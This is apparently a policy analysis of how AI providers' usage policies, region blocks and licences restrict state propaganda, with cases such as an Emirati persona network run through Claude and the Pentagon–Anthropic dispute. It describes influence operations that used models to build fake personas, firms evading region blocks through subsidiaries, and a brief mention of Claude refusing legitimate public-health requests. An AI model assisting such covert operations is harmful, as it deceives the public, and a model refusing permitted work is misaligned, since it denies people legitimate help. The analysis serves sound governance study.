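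The strongest objection to treating the policies as arms control, even informally, is that a company can change its own policy unilaterally. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) notes that companies often announce new terms through a pop-up, an email or a note on the policy page. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) cites press reports that OpenAI deleted its ban on using ChatGPT for "military and warfare" and that Google dropped a pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. Either side can also leave a tacit arms control arrangement, but the prospect of losing the other side's restraint discourages it. A provider that relaxes its rule on propaganda faces criticism, and perhaps legal trouble, but no rival drops a matching promise in response.

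### Supplier control

Supplier control does not need the buyer's consent, so the lack of that consent does not rule out describing a company's rules as arms control. Nuclear exporters are the best-known example. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023), the countries in the Nuclear Suppliers Group follow guidelines for their nuclear-related exports.

*Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe, 2019) argues that the spread of nuclear weapons largely depends on suppliers, buyers and "thwarters", the role the United States and the Soviet Union played when they blocked other countries' routes to the bomb. Without a cartel of suppliers to regulate transfers, more sellers enter the market and compete. Applied to language models, the theory suggests that OpenAI's refusal to serve influence operations matters only as long as the alternatives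 are worse or harder to get. Anthropic and a few other companies may refuse the same customers, but they do not control the whole market, and nobody has prevented the developers of DeepSeek and Qwen from giving their models away.

The supplier of a closed model keeps more control than the supplier of a reactor. A country keeps a reactor after delivery even if the seller later regrets the sale, whereas a model provider can cut off a customer at any time. The provider can also set conditions on use, such as letting an advertising agency use Claude to draft invoices but not to create fake journalists. Region blocks are a blunter form of control because they exclude people based on location, whatever they intend to do.

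A supplier's power over a customer also depends on how much the customer needs the product. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) uses the term "supplier boundary control" for the risk that a vendor's policies, updates or withdrawal of service will alter what a sovereign military can do in practice. The paper treats this as a danger to the buyer, but a provider that wants to constrain propagandists relies on the same mechanism, which works well only against customers who depend on the model. When the Pentagon decided in 2026 to stop using Anthropic's products, it allowed six months for the change, according to a University of Oxford expert comment (2026). An operator who wants a batch of tweets can switch to another model almost immediately.

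The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic also produced most of the recent argument about whether a company should have this power. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic would not permit mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 4 March 2026, the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred defense contractors from using Claude in their work for the department (*Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk*, Arms Control Today, 2026). In *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic*, Wildeford presents the government's argument that Raytheon does not choose the targets for its missiles, and that if every contractor could veto particular uses, the armed forces would face a patchwork of private restrictions.

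Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* reaches a related conclusion from the opposite political direction. It agrees with Anthropic's limits and condemns the government's response, but argues that elected representatives should decide such questions. Chatham House's *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) notes that restrictions on use are extremely common in technology contracts, which makes the episode look less exceptional. The Takshashila Institution's *The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026) notes the irony that Anthropic had helped persuade people that advanced AI was powerful enough to need non-proliferation controls, and the government then used the same reasoning to argue that a private company should not hold it.

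These objections to a company's authority are weaker when the customer is a foreign propagandist, since few people think a Russian contractor has a democratic right to an American company's model. But a foreign government may see the limits much as the Pentagon did, as interference by a private American company in a state's business.

Such one-sided limits could still count as arms control under one school of thought. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three aims that states have pursued under that name: disarmament, stability and advantage. Those who seek advantage believe that certain aggressive states cause wars, so they want stricter limits on those states than on themselves. Its examples include the Treaty of Versailles, which restricted German military power after the First World War, and the interwar naval agreements that held Japan to six-tenths of American and British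 strength. On this view, keeping language models from Russian and Chinese propagandists while allied governments use them freely could be a form of arms control. However, even Germany and Japan signed those agreements, and providers say their rules apply to everyone. Anthropic's published cases include officials of the United Arab Emirates, which is an American partner, and exiles opposed to Iran's government.

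### Five tests

Evidence can settle how the policies affect states, whatever the policies are called. Four of the tests below assess whether a provider's rule works as supplier control, and the last assesses whether other governments could ever come to regard it as a shared norm.

1. Does the rule cover the conduct? Operators use models for much more than writing posts. A policy that bans deceptive content may not clearly reach a user who asks for help with a progress report or for a list of a dissident's friends.
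2. Does the provider detect a breach? It has to notice the operation among millions of ordinary users, and early enough to matter. The cases that providers publish can show that they catch some operators, but not what share they catch.
3. Does the penalty bite? The operator has to lose something that takes time, money or skill to replace. Closing an account achieves little if the operator can open another the same day.
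4. Is there a ready substitute? A strict and well-enforced ban still fails if another provider or an open-weight model will do the job well enough. The answer may differ between writing articles and holding conversations.
5. Does the rule apply to friend and rival alike? A provider that enforces its policy only against its own government's adversaries gives that government an advantage, and the adversaries have little reason to accept the rule or copy it.

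## What do the policies forbid, and whom do they shut out?

Usage policies restrict what people do with a model, while region blocks restrict who may use it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid users from deceiving people about who is behind a message. OpenAI also forbids mass-produced campaign material, even from sponsors who name themselves. State propagandists who sign their work can therefore stay within most of these rules. But OpenAI and Anthropic refuse to serve anyone in Russia or China, whatever the purpose.

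### Deception or politics as the trigger

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, list most prohibited uses in phrases of a few words. A separate help page, OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, explains one of those phrases. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, whose current version took effect on 12 November 2026, is more detailed and describes propagandists' methods. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has been in force since 17 December 2024. For open-weight models, the relevant terms are in the licence that comes with the files.

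| Text | Deception and impersonation | Political content | Work for a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2026 | "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" | "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference" | Security, police and intelligence uses need OpenAI's approval |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Fake personas and outlets; to "intentionally conceal the sponsorship" of a message | Only if "false or misleading", or otherwise deceptive or disruptive | No surveillance, and no picking out content for a government to censor |
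| Google, December 2024 | Impersonation and false claims of human authorship, "in order to deceive" | Only misleading claims about "governmental or democratic processes" | No separate clause |
| Meta's Llama 4 licence, April 2025 | Disinformation, impersonation without consent, fake online engagement | No separate clause | No military use or espionage |
| DeepSeek-R1 licence (MIT), January 2025 | None | None | None |
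| Alibaba's Qwen3 licence (Apache 2.0), April 2025 | None | None | None |

Anthropic's rules focus on whether users hide the source of a message. Users may not invent people or news outlets to mislead others about where a message comes from or how many people share a view. They also may not spread content through apparently independent websites to hide a common source. A true message can still break these rules, so they would cover a fake think tank that republishes genuine scholarship. A single fake persona, with no coordination, is enough to break them.

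Other clauses apply to the firms that supply influence operations. Anthropic forbids users to build or maintain tools for deceptive campaigns, or to market and sell such campaigns as a service. This plainly covers the Turkish company whose software ran about a thousand fake accounts on X. Anthropic also bans a newer tactic, setting up websites that pose as independent sources so that search engines and chatbots will repeat their claims.

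Anthropic's rules already forbade most of this, but they were scattered across sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that the company gathered the rules into one section after finding state media, government propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude to run fake accounts and news sites. The new section covers commercial as well as political deception.

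Google's policy depends more openly on intent. Its clauses on impersonation, false expertise, democratic processes and authorship each end with the words "in order to deceive". The policy has no clause on political campaigning as such, so a party that uses Gemini, Google's chatbot, to write leaflets under its own name breaks no rule unless the leaflets are misleading.

OpenAI restricts both deception and certain political content, including campaigning, which it defines as "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, a political party or a ballot measure. The ban applies to everyone, including people with no link to a campaign, even if a person reviews each message before it goes out. OpenAI says its aim is to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI.

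That definition leaves out much of what states do to influence foreign opinion. A campaign to persuade Europeans that sanctions on Russia have failed, or Taiwanese readers that resistance is hopeless, need not mention any candidate, party or ballot. OpenAI would have to treat such a campaign as deception or, if it is aimed at legislators, as lobbying. So for most foreign influence operations, OpenAI's rule on politics adds little to the ban on deception that it shares with the other providers.

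### A signed speech, a broadcast script and fifty fake citizens

None of the three providers' policies forbids using a model to draft a speech that a minister will deliver in person, and OpenAI expressly allows help with remarks for a person to deliver, even during an election campaign. But Anthropic bans "deceptive or misleading information" about people, groups, events or laws, no matter who takes responsibility for the words, so a minister who used its model to write about an invented atrocity would breach its policy.

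The answer changes if the minister's staff cut the speech into thousands of messages, each adapted to a different group of voters and urging support for the governing party. OpenAI forbids this. Anthropic used to forbid it too, but it has lifted its general ban on using Claude to tailor appeals to particular voters, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*. Its current rules appear to allow such messages if they are honest and openly sponsored.

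A state broadcaster's script is harder to judge. If the station broadcasts it under its own name, listeners can tell who is speaking, and a breach depends mainly on whether the script is false, which a provider would have to check claim by claim. Anthropic also no longer counts journalism among the high-risk uses that require a qualified person to review the output and the user to disclose AI's role.

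The same script breaches Anthropic's policy once the broadcaster passes it to outlets that pretend to be independent, as Sputnik and RT contributors did. But that usually happens after the script is written and outside the provider's service. The operator who wrote scripts for the Wagner-founded radio station in the Central African Republic could have submitted identical requests whether or not the station told its listeners who was behind it, so a provider that sees only the script cannot tell which is the case.

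Fifty posts by invented citizens break all three providers' rules, for different reasons. Anthropic bans fake personas that mislead people about "how widely a view is held". OpenAI lists fake comments and other astroturfing among its prohibited campaign uses, and its general ban on deceit would cover posts on any other subject. Google's clause against claiming that a human alone wrote the content fits these posts better than its clause on impersonation, which refers to an individual "living or dead" and so fits an invented citizen badly.

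Operators also ask for help with work that never reaches the public. Using Claude to compile a file on a dissident in order to harass or intimidate that person breaches Anthropic's rules on surveillance. It is less clear whether a request for help with a progress report to a superior breaches Anthropic's policy, because the report is accurate and its reader knows who wrote it. The ban on contributing to systems that enable deceptive campaigns might cover it. OpenAI could refuse on simpler grounds, because its current policy forbids use for "national security, law enforcement, or intelligence purposes without our review and approval". The user linked to Chinese law enforcement would breach that rule however harmless the report looked.

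### Region blocks and ownership

All of these judgements require a provider to interpret what a user is doing, whereas a region block needs only the user's location or owner. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* make its list of supported countries a condition of the contract alongside the usage policy, so a customer in an excluded country is in breach regardless of what they use the model for. The block excludes a Russian broadcaster writing an openly signed script, which the usage policy might allow, as well as a Russian dissident who wants help rebutting that script.

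RTÉ reported in September 2025 that Anthropic already excluded companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Some had continued to use Claude through subsidiaries set up in other countries. In response, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the exclusion to organisations, "regardless of where they operate", if companies headquartered in unsupported countries own more than 50% of them, directly or indirectly. A Singapore firm with a Chinese parent is therefore barred, even if all its staff live in Singapore.

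Anthropic argued that authoritarian governments can legally compel companies under their control to share data or work with intelligence services, whatever the employees want. It also feared that such companies would use Claude's output to train competing models. It did not present the rule as a measure against propaganda. According to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025), this was the first time an American AI company had limited sales to Chinese-owned firms, and an executive put the cost in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars". A provider gives up far more revenue by limiting sales like this than by closing propagandists' accounts.

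The rule became more explicit in November 2026. According to the Russian newspaper report *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (Kommersant, 2026), the updated text covers organisations registered in Russia or under Russian majority control, whatever the nationality or location of their staff. It applies to Anthropic's own services and to Claude through cloud platforms and resellers. Anthropic described the change as a clarification. Kommersant linked it to the company's preparations to go public, for which it wanted to remove revenue from customers who broke the regional rules.

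Enforcement against individuals looks less consistent. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reported that some users had lost their accounts after verifying their identity with a Chinese passport, while others could still use Claude. Anthropic's rule concerns where a person lives, so a Chinese citizen in Paris should be eligible. In June 2026, the US government instead restricted access by nationality, ordering Anthropic to keep foreign nationals off two of its models. The company responded by disabling both models worldwide (Stanciuc, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, 2026).

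Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) credits the lack of OpenAI products in China with spurring Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Baidu to develop their own models. A block can therefore have the drawback of creating customers for substitutes. Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has also required prior approval for any service that gives other people direct access to its models. This closes a gap in a region block, since an unapproved reseller could otherwise give access to users OpenAI would have turned away.

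For propaganda, the largest gap in the ownership rule is that it doesn't cover who commissions the work. A Russian ministry can hire an advertising agency in France or Kenya that has no Russian shareholders, and the rule does not apply to the agency. Anthropic would have to catch the agency under its usage policy, by noticing the deception. The block does stop a state's own staff and the subsidiaries of its companies, unless they hide where they are or who owns them. Ant Group and ByteDance reportedly did this by using overseas entities and cloud services (Chang, 2026, *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*).

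The region rule is also openly partisan, unlike the usage policy. In its announcement, Anthropic calls on AI companies to ensure that their technologies "serve US and allied strategic interests". The usage policy forbids a Russian and a Frenchman alike to make fake posts, but the region rule allows only the Frenchman to use Claude for other purposes. Region blocks are therefore much closer to an export control, or to arms control that seeks an advantage over a rival, than to a common standard that Russia or China might eventually adopt.

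### How far the rules can change

A provider can change these rules at short notice. Anthropic published its latest policy on 8 October 2026, and it took effect five weeks later. OpenAI gave 30 days' notice. By comparison, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union required six months' notice of withdrawal, which the United States gave before leaving in 2002.

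Earlier versions of OpenAI's policies show how much the rules on politics can change. In February 2021 OpenAI did not permit tools that generated tweets or Instagram posts. Until November 2022 it also required developers to register their applications, then replaced registration with monitoring. By January 2024 its main concern was elections. Fung, in *OpenAI sets rules to combat election misinformation*, reported that the company had barred political campaigns from using its tools and had banned chatbots that posed as candidates or government agencies. The company explained that it did not yet know enough about how its tools might be used for personal persuasion, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI knows its tech might get misused in major elections*. Nearly three years later, OpenAI still bans mass campaign messages but welcomes campaigns as customers for research, planning and speechwriting.

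Anthropic's rules have changed more. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) already forbade "coordinated inauthentic behavior", the term social media companies use for networks of accounts that mislead people about who runs them. *U.S. elections readiness* (2024) describes a ban on all political campaigning and lobbying. *Usage policy update* (2025) explains that the company relaxed that ban in August 2025 because users had complained that it obstructed policy research, civic education and political writing. Anthropic kept restrictions on deception, disrupting elections and targeting voters, then dropped the blanket ban on personalised targeting in November 2026.

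Anthropic has loosened its rules on political content while making its rules on concealing who is behind content more detailed. That makes enforcement harder, because a provider can recognise a campaign leaflet from its text but can't tell from the text whether an author is invented.

Google has changed its rules least. 9to5Google found no new prohibitions in the December 2024 rewrite, but found a new clause that lets Google make exceptions, for instance where "substantial benefits to the public" outweigh the harm. OpenAI and Anthropic can also make exceptions for approved partners and certain government customers.

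### Persuasion leaves OpenAI's list of tracked risks

OpenAI once had a rule about persuasion that applied to the company itself as well as to its users. Its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, listed four dangerous abilities the company would measure before releasing a model: persuasion, cybersecurity, autonomy, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI rated each from low to critical, and would not release a model that still rated high or critical with safeguards in place. In 2024 it rated GPT-4o medium for persuasion and low for the rest.

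In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of risks its framework tracks, which now covers biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI now addresses persuasion through the Model Spec (its description of how its models should behave), its ban on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse, including influence operations.

The company said it would track an ability only if it posed a plausible, measurable and severe new risk whose harm would be sudden or impossible to remedy. It defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Propaganda does not fit these criteria well, because its effects are usually gradual and sometimes barely detectable, as in the field experiment by Velez and colleagues.

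One critic, Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told *Fortune* that OpenAI was wrong to downgrade the risk of deception while language models were becoming more persuasive. Experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues support his point about persuasiveness, since further training by OpenAI made GPT-4o markedly more persuasive in conversation.

A provider can ban a propagandist under its usage policy once a model is on sale, but only a rule about the model itself can delay its release. The change therefore left OpenAI relying on its ability to find misuse, with no published threshold for holding back a persuasive model.

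In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, with a threshold for models that could be misused to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Meta's February 2025 framework covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Anthropic's May 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy set thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research.

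Anthropic instead tests whether its models follow the usage policy. Its *Election safeguards update* describes a test of 300 harmful and 300 legitimate requests about elections. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. In longer simulated conversations that followed the steps of an influence operation, the figures fell to 94% and 90%. These tests measure whether a model refuses, not how persuasive it would be if it complied.

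A European code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, partly fills the gap. It lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most capable models should assess. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the French developer Mistral signed the code. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign. By signing, OpenAI agreed to assess a risk that it removed from its own list.

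### What a licence can do

A licence for an open-weight model, like a software licence, lets people copy and use the files on certain conditions, and anyone who breaks the conditions loses that permission. Meta's Llama licences incorporate a list of forbidden uses, which includes disinformation, and require users to delete the model if Meta ends the agreement. If a user kept using it, Meta could in principle sue for breach of contract or copyright infringement.

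Its legal position is uncertain because courts have not settled whether copyright protects model weights. Copyright normally protects human expression, and the weights are numbers that a training process produced automatically. A contract claim avoids that question but works only against people who accepted the terms, and someone who got the files from a third party may never have accepted them.

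The practical obstacles are greater. Meta would have to discover the misuse without any record of requests, and it is seldom possible to tell from published text which model wrote it. Wack and colleagues could tell that DC Weekly used GPT-3 only because the site had accidentally published the model's notes. Meta would then have to identify the operator and find a court that could enforce its judgment. A foreign ministry could plead state immunity, and a contractor in St Petersburg could ignore the ruling.

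Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's army had used an early Llama model to build a chatbot for military work. Meta replied that the use was unauthorised and violated its policy, but the researchers already had the model files, and Meta had no technical means of taking them back.

Many developers no longer impose such conditions. DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 under a licence that banned military use and spreading verifiable falsehoods to harm others. It released R1 a month later under the MIT licence, a standard software licence that requires little more than keeping the copyright notice. Alibaba published the Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0, which also doesn't restrict what the models are used for, and Mistral has used the same licence for many of its models. An operator who uses a model under either of these licences to write posts for fifty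 fake citizens may break a law or a social media company's rules, but does not break the licence.

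## Do the policies bind the providers' own governments?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google write their public rules against deception for every user. But all three are American companies that sell to the US government, and a government contract can replace those rules. If such contracts let American agencies do what the policies forbid everyone else, the rules do not apply equally to the United States and its rivals. Providers have exposed operators in countries friendly to the United States, including officials of one government, but they have much less power over the US government.

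### What the US military has done, and what it wants to buy

In June 2024 Reuters revealed that the US military had secretly campaigned against Chinese medical aid in the Philippines at the height of the Covid-19 pandemic. TimesLIVE's *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024), a reprint of the investigation, describes at least 300 fake accounts on X that posed as Filipinos. The accounts disparaged Chinese face masks, test kits and the Sinovac vaccine, the first Covid-19 vaccine available to Filipinos. According to Scientific American's *The Pentagon's Antivaccine Propaganda Endangered Public Health and Tarnished U.S. Credibility*, President Trump's secretary of defense approved the programme and the Biden administration ended it. An officer who took part told Reuters, "We weren't looking at this from a public health perspective."

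Posts from accounts posing as Filipinos would break all three providers' rules today. But the campaign ended in mid-2021, according to Democracy Now!, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. It is good evidence that the Pentagon has been willing to run covert influence operations, but it doesn't provide any evidence that the Pentagon uses language models for them.

The evidence that the military wants AI for this kind of work is more recent. The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* (2025) describes a list of technology that US Special Operations Command hoped to buy within five to seven years. One item was a team of language-model agents with specialised roles, "to increase the scale of influence operations". The system would monitor online discussion, reply to posts, "suppress dissenting arguments" and produce source material for others to cite. It would also examine the profiles of people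 who tried to discredit the command's messages, then write messages aimed at them. Planners could rehearse a campaign on simulated societies.

This is a list of intended purchases, so it does not establish that anyone built the system or which company's model would run it. Nor does it prove that the messages would hide their source, because military information support operations (the armed forces' name for psychological operations) include openly American messages. A list from Joint Special Operations Command, a secretive counterterrorism unit, points more clearly to deception. Futurism reported that the unit hoped to buy technology to generate convincing online personas with faces, backgrounds, video and sound.

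Dan Lessard, a spokesman for Special Operations Command, told The Intercept that the command's AI tools require human oversight and that its online operations do not target the American public, but he gave no such assurance about foreigners.

William Marcellino of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that works for the Pentagon, defended the plans by arguing that Russia and China already run AI-enabled campaigns and that countering them probably requires AI on a similar scale. This is the usual logic of an arms race, in which each side builds a capability because the other has it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, replied that a system built to counter propaganda can produce it in exactly the same way.

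Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, a former Pentagon adviser, doubted that the tools would achieve much. He pointed to a network of Twitter and Facebook accounts that US Central Command had secretly run to spread bogus news articles. The network had failed to gain a following when researchers exposed it in 2022, and it embarrassed the Pentagon.

### Government contracts and the ban on deception

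Anthropic's usage policy allows the company to tailor its restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026), dated 16 March, gives the example of foreign intelligence analysis by carefully selected agencies. It says all other restrictions remain, including the bans on disinformation campaigns, censorship and domestic surveillance. Under that wording, a psychological operations unit could not use Claude to create fake Filipino personas.

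The terms Anthropic agreed with the Pentagon were looser than this example suggests. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by January 2026 the military version of the policy also permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. During negotiations over a new contract, Anthropic agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions but insisted on keeping those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* (2026), describes the offer as Claude with no usage restrictions except those two.

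Neither of those restrictions concerns propaganda, so Anthropic seems to have been willing to drop its ban on covert influence operations for this one customer, as long as the work was lawful. This isn't certain, because a company can refuse to bargain over two uses without agreeing to every other use. Anthropic's page dated 16 March, after the talks had failed, also still lists the ban on disinformation.

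On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of defense, instructed officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract the department uses to buy AI services. American law and Pentagon policy generally forbid military propaganda aimed at Americans, but in a 2019 defence act Congress affirmed that the military may conduct clandestine operations in the "information environment" abroad. Even without mentioning propaganda, a contract with Hegseth's clause would therefore permit much of what a provider's public policy forbids.

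The instruction covers the other leading American providers too. In mid-2025 the Pentagon made agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. OpenAI announced a further agreement, for classified work, just as the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic collapsed. OpenAI publicly ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, but not deceiving foreigners. Its usage policy would still require a military propaganda unit to get approval for national security work, but OpenAI could grant it. Google could allow the unit's work under its exception for public benefit.

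Even a ban that survived the negotiations would be hard to enforce. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used the model. The government version of Claude recorded a risk score for each request, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. A military unit using Claude inside the Pentagon's own systems would be nearly as invisible to Anthropic as someone running an open-weight model at home, though the unit would still depend on the company for new versions.

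### Who sets the limits for a state customer?

The outcome of the public dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon affects any provider that might refuse its own government, although the dispute did not involve propaganda. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to offer Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with "all lawful uses". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to keep two restrictions, on lethal autonomous warfare and on the surveillance of Americans. He said that Claude was not yet reliable enough for the first, where a mistake could have grave consequences, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not a private company, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

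Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. According to the court's account, which the government did not dispute, he called the company's concerns "understandable" but said the department's many other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the department would label the company a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on government systems. Or it might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. When Anthropic refused, President Trump accused it of trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution".

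The government argues that an army cannot depend on a tool whose maker has a say in how soldiers use it. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes Attorney General Todd Blanche, who wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, makes a narrower argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

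Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had applied the label under two different laws, and the courts have disagreed. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for its public criticism. By then the government had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic could reach into Claude after delivery, and had conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Lin also noted that the department had kept negotiating after it applied the label. But she wrote that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) predicted that the government would appeal.

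On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label under the other law, by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought it reasonable to designate a company that had refused to allow these uses. In the majority opinion, Judge Gregory Katsas gave weight to Hegseth's fear that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. A model can refuse legitimate work without anyone at the company intervening. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude turned down some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic arranged suitable access. Those refusals came from the model's built-in safeguards, whereas the two restrictions in dispute were contract terms.

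Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Anthropic argues that the ruling leaves American firms open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 20 November, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Unless the court rehears the case, the Pentagon may keep Anthropic out of its contracts.

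Under either ruling, the government can hire another provider, so a company that refused to write covert propaganda for the Pentagon would lose the work without preventing the propaganda, as long as a competitor was willing to write it. The appeals court's ruling adds the risk of being blacklisted, which Anthropic says has cost it billions of dollars in business. Banning foreign propagandists carries no comparable cost, so providers have a commercial incentive to be stricter with them than with their own government.

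### Enforcement against American partners

Providers have accused other governments, and not only hostile ones. The clearest case is the United Arab Emirates, which hosts American forces. In September 2026 Anthropic said with high confidence that Emirati officials were behind a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement that the UAE has banned as terrorist. A single user ran the campaign through an AI persona called "Deadshot". An instruction file gave Claude the same mission across hundreds of sessions and listed senior Emirati officials as the recipients of the work.

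The user built and paid for a network of about 300 fake influencer accounts. An internal report called the network's apparent independence its "greatest strategic asset". The user also created a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss organisation and published human rights reports written for the state. The user had Claude research people who might hold the UAE to account, profiling 18 members of the European Parliament and compiling dossiers on UN Special Rapporteurs (independent experts who report to the UN) who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan's civil war.

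Claude also wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council as if they were independent Sudanese witnesses. The user took on the identity of a real Sudanese human rights organisation and made sure that neither speech mentioned the UAE. In its summary of trends, Anthropic refers to testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", but in its account of the case it says it cannot confirm that any of the testimony reached its intended audience. Only the drafting is well established. Anthropic placed the operation in Category 3 of the Breakout Scale because it ran on several platforms, but Anthropic had no proof that it affected policy.

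In the same report, Anthropic identified the French agency with the fake news sites as LKM Company, and the Turkish firm behind the Malaysian platform as BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, of Istanbul. BBS had also sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success.

Two years earlier, in May 2024, OpenAI had named a company in an allied country as the source of covert posts about the war in Gaza and India's election. The company was STOIC, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv. The following month *The New York Times* reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had commissioned the Gaza campaign, which the ministry denied.

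| Operator | Provider and year | Relation to the United States | Whom the provider held responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Deadshot" network | Anthropic, 2026 | The UAE is a security partner | Emirati officials |
| LKM Company | Anthropic, 2026 | France is a NATO ally | The firm, with its clients unknown |
| BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri | Anthropic, 2026 | Turkey is a NATO ally | The firm |
| STOIC | OpenAI, 2024 | Israel is a close ally | The firm |
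| Media staff of the People's Mojahedin | Anthropic, 2026 | Opponents of Iran's government | Staff of the movement's outlets |

### Do the reports follow American foreign policy?

The Intercept observed that public alarm about AI propaganda usually treats the United States as a target, not a perpetrator. The threat reports might draw a similar complaint, since none of Anthropic's nine cases originated in the United States. The company names Russian and Iranian state bodies, but in France and Turkey it names only private firms. It also blocks whole countries on grounds that include American strategic interests, and shares its findings with authorities when it considers that appropriate.

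The cases fit poorly with the idea that Anthropic simply follows Washington's preferences. If it did, it would have had good reason to leave out the Emirati operation, which targeted the Muslim Brotherhood, some of whose branches Trump had ordered officials to begin designating as terrorist organisations in November 2025. Anthropic also banned the operators from the People's Mojahedin, which the United States removed from its list of terrorist organisations in 2012. None of the nine influence operations originated in China, America's main rival, although OpenAI's reports include several Chinese cases.

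News coverage can also make the reports seem more one-sided than they are. When The Intercept described OpenAI's May 2024 report, it listed the Iranian, Chinese and Russian operations and left out the Israeli firm.

Firms may appear more often than governments in the allied cases because contractors hide their clients. LKM Company did so, although Anthropic found signs that the company's work served someone with a stake in the conflict between Congo and Rwanda. The Emirati user, by contrast, named officials in Claude's instructions. Outside tips also influence which operations a provider finds. Anthropic began its investigation in the Central African Republic after hearing from researchers who track the Wagner Group, and few such groups are likely to watch American contractors as closely.

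The absence of American state operations from the published cases is the hardest part of the record to interpret. It is consistent with the US military not using Claude for covert propaganda, but also with the military doing so inside its own systems, where Anthropic would have no requests to investigate. Being a US partner has not kept a government out of the reports when its operators used an ordinary account. A better test would be an American unit or military contractor running fake personas through such an account, where the provider could see the requests. The company would then have to decide whether to ban and publicly name an arm of its own government, which is also one of the authorities with which it shares its findings.

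## How does a provider find an operation and remove it?

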